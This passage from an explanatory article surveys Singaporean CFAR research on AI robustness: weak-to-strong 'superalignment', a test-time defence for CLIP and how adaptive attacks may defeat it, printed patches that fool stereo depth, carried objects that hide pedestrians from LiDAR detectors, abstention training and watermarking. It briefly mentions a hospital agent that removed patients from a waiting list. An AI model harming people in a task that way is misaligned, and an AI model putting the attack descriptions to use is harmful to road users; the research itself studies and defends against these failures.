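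min over θ of the average of max ℓ(f(x + δ), y)

Each round has an inner step, which attacks the current program's training images, and an outer step, which adjusts θ so that the program classifies the attacked copies correctly. The repeated attacks add a lot of computation to training, and the program often becomes less accurate on clean images.

### Robust SuperAlignment: a weaker teacher for a stronger model

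Copying robustness from a model that already has it is one way to avoid the full effort of training for it. In earlier CFAR work, Dong, Koniusz and colleagues studied how to compress a large robust model into a small one (*Robust Distillation via Untargeted and Targeted Intermediate Adversarial Samples*, 2024). *Confound from All Sides, Distill with Resilience* (2025) extends this to vision-language models, using attacked images that push the model towards several different mistakes.

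In *Robust SuperAlignment*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reverse the direction by having a weaker model teach a stronger one. The idea comes from OpenAI's work on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) recounts that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model. The trained model usually performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, well above its teacher but below GPT-4's full capability.

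Dong and colleagues argue that this method usually fails to pass on robustness because its training data contain no attacked images. In the simplest version of their remedy, the weak model would label an ordinary image, engineers would attack the image, and the strong model would learn to give the attacked copy the same label. No person would have to label the images. Because the strong model can also learn the weak model's mistakes, their full method adjusts how much weight the weak model's guidance receives and refines the guidance itself.

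An independent study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), found that the plain method of learning from weak teachers fails when the data shift, and often leaves the strong model worse than its teachers. Dong and colleagues analyse when robustness can transfer and report that their method works across a range of vision-language benchmarks. *Text as Partial Constraint* (2026), which uses their method as a baseline, groups it with methods that need extra computation to generate attacks or run a teacher.

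The name "superalignment" can also mislead, because it suggests control over the goals of very capable systems. The strong model here learns to keep its answers steady when someone tampers with an image. That training would not help with the hospital agent that removed patients from the waiting list.

### Self-Calibrated Consistency: a defence that attacks back

Many organisations use a vision-language model such as CLIP but lack the means to retrain it. *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence they could use, which alters each image before the model classifies it and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

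An attack on CLIP moves an image's features away from those of the phrase that names its category. An earlier defence, test-time counterattack (TTC), adds a second small change that pushes the features away from where the attack left them. Liu and colleagues found that this push can carry an image towards another wrong category. Their method, SCC, gives the push a direction:

1. Run a short TTC counterattack on the image.
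2. Make two copies of the result, flip one of them, add random noise to both, and average CLIP's predictions.
3. Sharpen the average by squaring each probability and rescaling, so that 60% and 40% become 69% and 31%.
4. Mix the phrases' features in those proportions to form a target.
5. Return to the original image and search for a small change that moves it towards the target and away from the strongest competitor.
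6. Classify the repaired image by averaging over flipped and noisy copies again.

The team tested SCC on 16 general image collections and six medical ones. The table gives averages over the 16 general collections, with a ten-step attack that could change each pixel value by one level out of 255. TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE are versions of CLIP made with other researchers' adversarial training methods.

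| Method | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no defence | 61.5% | 2.7% |
| TeCoA | 40.3% | 26.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 42.3% | 28.8% |
| FARE | 51.0% | 20.0% |
| TTC | 59.8% | 39.2% |
| SCC | 60.2% | 51.7% |

When the attack could change each value by four levels, SCC's accuracy fell to 27.9%, compared with 20.6% for TTC and 10.7% for the best adversarially trained model. On the medical collections, Liu and colleagues used BioMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. The one-level attack reduced its average accuracy from 44.9% to 0.1%, and SCC raised it to 34.0%.

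Most of SCC's advantage comes from averaging over copies. With neither of its two main parts, accuracy on the 16 attacked collections was 39.2%. The text-based target alone raised it to 39.8%, the averaging alone to 48.0%, and the two together to 51.7%.

### Did the attacker know about the defence?

A*STAR credits SCC with "significantly improving zero-shot robustness", meaning robustness on tasks the model was not specifically trained for. The reliability of the figures depends on what the attacker knew. Defences that act at test time often look strong because they confuse the standard attack, but fail when someone adapts the attack to them.

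According to a copy of its rules on Ecosyste.ms, RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, accepts only defences that use no randomness and run no optimisation loop, because other defences often just make gradient attacks harder. SCC uses randomness and runs an optimisation loop.

One entry in the ranking shows how an apparent gain can disappear under a different attack. Researchers added a component called MeanSparse to an adversarially trained model, which raised its score under the standard attack from 42.67% to 44.78%. An attack that worked around the component then brought the score down to 42.25%, slightly below the model's score without it.

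In their October 2025 preprint, Liu and colleagues give the attacker full access to CLIP's parameters and gradients but no access to what happens at test time. The attacker therefore prepares images against undefended CLIP, and SCC repairs them afterwards. Liu and colleagues call these attacks adaptive, although the attacks are not adapted to SCC.

One result suggests that it matters whether the attacker knows about SCC. On a set of tissue images with two categories, SCC was 54.4% accurate on clean images and 70.0% on attacked ones. Tampering with an image should not make it easier to classify. A likely explanation is that the attack pushes each image away from its true category, so a defence that reverses the push can identify that category. An attacker who knew about SCC would have no reason to push images in a way that helps it do this.

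The comparison with adversarially trained models is also uneven. Those models have no extra step at test time, so the attack on them covered the whole system. Their figures of 20% to 29% are therefore probably closer to their true robustness than SCC's 51.7% is to its own. This criticism applies less to Robust SuperAlignment because its robustness is in its parameters, but its results still depend on how hard the testers searched for successful attacks.

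Detectors can have the same weakness. An attacker might change a few pixels of the sofa so that DUL's scatter narrows and the detector accepts it. Zhang and colleagues' main tests of DUL used ordinary unknown images that nobody had altered to look familiar, and Ni and colleagues list no attacks among their tests of DAPPr.

SCC's figures are informative about attackers who are unaware of it. Many applications rely on the same few public models, so someone could prepare images against standard CLIP and try them on all of those applications. For an attacker who has read the paper, a fair test would run SCC inside every step of the attack and average over its random noise. Real attackers could do this too, since SCC takes about an eightieth of a second per image.

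## How does CFAR test and protect systems in use?

### A target for self-driving cars

The attacks on SCC changed pixels in stored image files. An attacker rarely has access to a car's files, but can put an object beside the road for the car's sensors to pick up. The object has to fool the car at many distances and angles, and in changing light.

Singapore set up a competition for defences against physical attacks of this kind. AI Singapore organised the Robust AI Grand Challenge with a technology directorate of the Ministry of Defence and DSO National Laboratories, a defence research organisation. It offered three teams up to S$4 million each over three years to work on three tasks:

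- object detection, which finds and names things such as cars and pedestrians
- stereo depth estimation, which works out distances from two cameras
- semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a category such as road or pavement

The teams had to design systems that recover at least 80% of their original accuracy after a physical attack. A detector with 90% accuracy would therefore meet the target at 72%, with its error rate rising from 10% to 28%. Despite the word "recover", the challenge is about withstanding attacks in CFAR's 2022 terms, because the defence has to work while the attack object is in view.

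CFAR scientist Guo Qing was a co-investigator on one of the teams, led by Liu Yang of Nanyang Technological University. According to A*STAR's *AI Singapore Grand Challenge in Robust AI*, the team thought existing attacks and defences were both too limited. The attacks varied only one or two physical factors at a time, and most defences relied on a single camera view or a single type of sensor. The team proposed using one neural implicit representation of the whole scene for both attack and defence. This is a network that learns a scene from recordings and can then predict how it looks from positions where no camera stood.

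Researchers could add rain to such a scene, move a pedestrian or insert an attack object, then run the car's programs on the result. For defence, the representation would combine data from several cameras and other sensors. If a camera program classifies the road as empty where a laser scanner detects a solid surface, that mismatch is a reason for the car to slow down.

The project began on 1 July 2023, with two years for development and a third for field tests, according to Wiley Industry News' *Robust computer vision systems for autonomous vehicles* (2023). Team member Xie Xiaofei said at the time that systems had reached 80% on certain benchmarks but not on real-world data. The other two teams chose defences that change while the car is running. AI Singapore's *Development of Stable, Robust and Secure Intelligent Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a network that adjusts its own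 behaviour in real time. Five of that team's nine investigators came from A*STAR. AI Singapore's *Holistic Moving Target Defence for Autonomous Driving Perception* describes a system that keeps replacing its models, so attackers have less time to study each one.

A final evaluation near the end of the three years, around mid-2026 on that schedule, was to decide which teams would receive up to S$5 million more to adapt their methods for civilian and military use. AI Singapore describes the procedure on its challenge page but names no winner there, so it is unclear from the page whether any team reached 80%.

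### A nearby board that seems far away

A stereo system compares pictures from two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object shifts a lot between the two pictures and a distant one hardly shifts at all. If f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras and d the shift in pixels, the object's distance is

z = fB/d

With f = 700 and B = 0.5 metres, an object 5 metres away shifts by 70 pixels. If the program matches the wrong points and finds a shift of 10 pixels, it places the object 35 metres away.

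Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed in *DepthVanish* that a printed patch can cause this kind of mistake. Its repeating pattern gives the program several plausible matches. The team, which included Guo and Tsang, digitally inserted patches into street scenes and measured the share of pixels that each of five depth models placed much too far away. On one standard driving dataset, the share was 55% for PSMNet, 92% for STTR and 97% for DeepPruner. When the team used patterns from earlier attacks as patches, the share was between 2% and 8% across the five models.

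In physical trials, Xing and colleagues photographed printed patches with a phone, moving it by hand to imitate two cameras. The depth errors were smaller than in the digital tests, which they attributed to lighting and the imprecise photographs. The patches also disrupted an Intel RealSense, a commercial depth camera, from several angles, but the team presents those results as images without a failure rate. The percentages come from running software on edited pictures, and the team did not test the patches by driving a car towards them.

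A patch made for one model often worked on the others. This is a problem for a defence that relies on swapping models, which works only if the models differ enough that one patch does not fool them all. Checking the distance with another kind of sensor seems more promising. A laser scanner, for example, times its own pulses, so it does not need to match patterns between pictures.

### Pedestrians that a laser detector misses

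Laser scanning, or LiDAR, also has weaknesses. The scanner produces a cloud of points, and a detector program looks for groups shaped like cars or people. *OBJVanish* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when pedestrians carry things. Three of the paper's nine authors worked at CFAR.

In simulation, six detectors found 76% to 96% of ordinary pedestrians, depending on the detector and scene. When the team combined the pedestrians with objects such as boxes and umbrellas, the detectors found only 10% to 38%. Changing only the pedestrians' reflectivity or shape had less effect, and the effect varied between detectors.

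Li and colleagues then searched for combinations of real objects that would make a person hard to detect. At a vehicle test field, a participant carried the objects towards a stationary car fitted with a laser scanner. The table gives the range across the six detectors. A scanner with more beams records more points on each object.

| Scanner and direction of walking | Cases in which the detector missed the person |
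|---|---|
| 32 beams, towards the car | 90.6% to 96.2% |
| 64 beams, towards the car | 85.2% to 95.0% |
| 128 beams, towards the car | 81.6% to 90.6% |
| 128 beams, across its path | 72.0% to 83.2% |

Weather and speed made little difference. Better scanners helped, but most cases went undetected even with the best one. The trial tested the detectors without the cameras that many self-driving cars also use, and it did not test whether a moving car would brake.

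The scanner still picked up laser pulses reflected from a person holding a large box, but the program failed to recognise the resulting points as a person. A car that stops for any solid object in its path might therefore be safe in this situation, unlike one that relies on the detector's bounding boxes.

One comparison suggests that the detectors can fail even without an attacker. When Li and colleagues chose the objects and poses at random, the detectors still missed an average of 71%, compared with 88% with the full search. If that holds outside the tests, a courier carrying a bulky parcel is at risk. This is ordinary distribution shift, and the known first remedy is to add many more examples of people carrying things to the training data.

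### The Ministry of Defence's test platform

CFAR scientists have also worked on a platform for running many such tests. Zhang presented it in the August 2025 talk, and it is described in the slides as Singapore's largest platform for evaluating the robustness of autonomous vehicles. The platform, organised by the Ministry of Defence, had at least 19 attacks, 13 defences, 14 models and six datasets, and included physical tests at a national centre.

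Testing every attack on every model with every defence would take 3,458 combinations, though many make no sense, such as a camera attack on a laser detector. Testing many combinations is useful because a defence that works against one attack may do nothing against another, or may make the other more effective. In one of the two examples in the slides, a fake person makes a car slow down or brake on a bridge. In the other, somebody carries a patch over a crossing and misleads the depth estimate. Making a detector more sensitive so that it misses fewer real people will probably also make the car brake for more fake ones.

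Zhang's slides give the size of the platform but no results, so they don't show which of the 13 defences worked. Other groups are building similar tools. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) combine simulation with feedback from a physical vehicle in *MetAdv*, and call evaluating robustness in driving "a critical and unresolved challenge".

### BARREL: teaching a model to say "I don't know"

A language model asked about something its training did not cover tends to give a fluent answer anyway, much as a detector might label the sofa on the road as a sign. In *BARREL*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this in three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The team was based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and several members had posts at CFAR.

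The models wrote more when they were wrong than when they were right, and Yang and colleagues identified two patterns. In "last-minute guessing", a model reasons at length without reaching a conclusion and then commits to an answer. In "second-thought spiraling", it finds the right answer early and goes on to reject it. The training has three steps:

1. Ask the model each training question many times. The question counts as known if at least one of the answers is correct.
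2. Have GPT-4 write examples of good reasoning and train the model on them. For a known question, the example compares the right answer with alternatives and confirms it. For an unknown one, it considers several candidates, finds too little evidence for any and ends with "I don't know".
3. Let the model answer questions itself and reward the results, with 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

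The rewards determine how sure a model should be before it answers. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. Declining earns −0.5, so a model that maximised its reward would guess whenever p was above 0.25. More generally, if declining earns r, the threshold is (1 + r)/2. A hospital that wanted answers only at 90% confidence would need r = 0.8, but Yang and colleagues found that setting r too high made their models decline too often.

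At r = −1, declining is penalized as much as a wrong answer, so the threshold falls to zero. Models trained this way almost never declined, even though they had already learned to decline in step 2. This is direct evidence that later training can erase a safeguard, which is a concern with continual learning.

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model on 3,000 factual questions. Distillation here means training on reasoning written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

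| Training | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 38.4% | 0.9% | 60.7% | 39.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no reward for declining | 47.2% | 0.3% | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| BARREL, steps 1 and 2 only | 31.9% | 17.9% | 50.2% | 46.6% |
| BARREL | 40.7% | 29.7% | 29.6% | 61.6% |

Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, BARREL lowered the share of correct answers by 6.5 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 22.9 points. On a newer model, Qwen3-8B, it cut wrong answers from 49.2% to 19.6% and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Scores on a mathematics test rose or fell by about a point for the two models the team checked.

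The reliability score needs some care. If A is the share of correct answers and q the share of questions declined, the team's definition simplifies to

reliability = A + q(1 − q)

The second term is largest when a model declines half the questions. Suppose a model can correctly answer only 10% of the questions in a set. If it answers those and declines the rest, it makes no mistakes and scores 19%. If it declines only half the set and gets 40% of the set wrong, it scores 35%. When questions are very hard, the measure gives the less honest model a higher score, so the share of wrong answers is a better guide for a hospital.

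By that standard, BARREL's gain is large but incomplete, because the 8-billion-parameter model still got almost 30% of the questions wrong. BARREL-trained models do seem to have learned something general about when to decline. They declined most questions on a harder set, where accuracy was around 3%, and over 96% of questions that have no answer. These were small models answering short factual questions, whereas a long medical case could mix facts a model can recall reliably with facts it can't.

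CFAR co-authors also study safety failures that emerge over long conversations and in models that search the web.

### Mask Image Watermarking: a signature that survives cropping

Declining to answer helps the person who asked the question, but not someone who later finds a generated or altered picture and wants to know where it came from. A watermark can carry that information in the picture itself.

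In *Mask Image Watermarking*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hide a 32-bit code in an image. The code has about 4.3 billion possible values and could identify the owner of the image or the program that generated it. An encoder network writes the code as small changes to the pixels, making the changes weaker where people would notice them. To read the code, a decoder first finds the parts of the image that still carry the signal and blanks out the rest, then reads the bits from what remains.

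Older methods read the whole image at once, so they can miss the few patches of watermark that survive after someone replaces other parts of the image. Hu and colleagues trained their decoder on images with watermarks in only some regions, and damaged those images with compression, noise, rotation and other edits. One version of the method marks the whole image, so a region without the watermark has probably been altered. The other marks a chosen area, such as a face or a logo.

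After compression, blurring, noise and colour changes, both versions recovered 100.00% of the bits, to two decimal places. After rotation, perspective changes and flips, the whole-image version recovered 99.98%, compared with 89.8% for WAM, the strongest earlier method for marking parts of an image. A code is useful only if all its bits are right. If each bit's errors were independent, a 99.98% recovery rate would give a fully correct code about 99% of the time, and an 89.8% rate only about 3% of the time. Errors probably cluster in certain images, which would narrow that gap. The method also recovered nearly all the bits when only 5% of the image carried the watermark.

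Someone who wants to remove a watermark can pass the image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and redraws it. Hu and colleagues trained their method for about five more hours against three such networks, which brought watermark recovery close to 100% but slightly weakened the method against other edits. They also acknowledge visible flaws in some images, mostly on smooth backgrounds. A missing watermark does not show that a picture is genuine, because many image generators may not add one.

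### Attack first, or defend first?

In its account of Guo's project, A*STAR argues that an effective way to build robust models is to develop physical attacks first, then defences, and repeat. This order makes sense because researchers need an attack to measure how much accuracy a defence recovers. SCC's results showed that an uninformed attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. Attacks also reveal faults that carmakers can then fix.

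But publishing an attack protects no one until somebody deploys a defence, and anyone can read the paper in the meantime. A manufacturer has to build a fix, check that it does not cause false braking, and install it in cars already on the road. *DepthVanish* and *OBJVanish* both end with a call for stronger defences, but neither lists a defence among its contributions. Attack research also earns recognition in its own right. Guo's team came second in a contest on attacking vision models, a result A*STAR celebrates in *Runner-up Award at CVPR 2024 Workshop Challenge*.

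This objection is stronger against *DepthVanish*, which leaves manufacturers without an obvious repair, than against *OBJVanish*, which exposes a gap in detectors that could hurt people even if no attacker read the paper. It doesn't apply to CFAR's protective methods, which include BARREL, the watermark, adversarial training and the test-time defences. The imbalance is in the driving research, where the papers with physical trials are attacks and Zhang's slides give no results for the defences.

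The delay matters now because driverless vehicles already run on Singapore's roads. *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA's first report on safety* (Lim, 2026) reports seven incidents since July, none of which caused deaths or injuries.

There is little evidence that CFAR's driving defences have reached such vehicles. AI Singapore's *Towards Building Unified Autonomous Vehicle Scene Representation for Physical AV Adversarial Attacks* is a proposal for defences that makers can easily integrate into existing products. In 2023, Xie told Wiley Industry News that the team hoped Desay SV Automotive and CETRAN, a vehicle testing centre, would adopt its technology. The Singapore Institute of Technology (SIT) says that the methods of the moving-target team, which is not CFAR's, will be "tested and deployed" in DSO's vehicle, but this is also only a plan.

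Deepfake detection is closer to deployment than the driving work. Zhang lists a partnership with AGIL Trust, described in the slides as Singapore's national digital trust infrastructure, to detect deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people). The detector came second in an international competition organised by Facebook, and a version runs on a user's own device. The slides do not include the number of users or the detector's error rate outside the competition.
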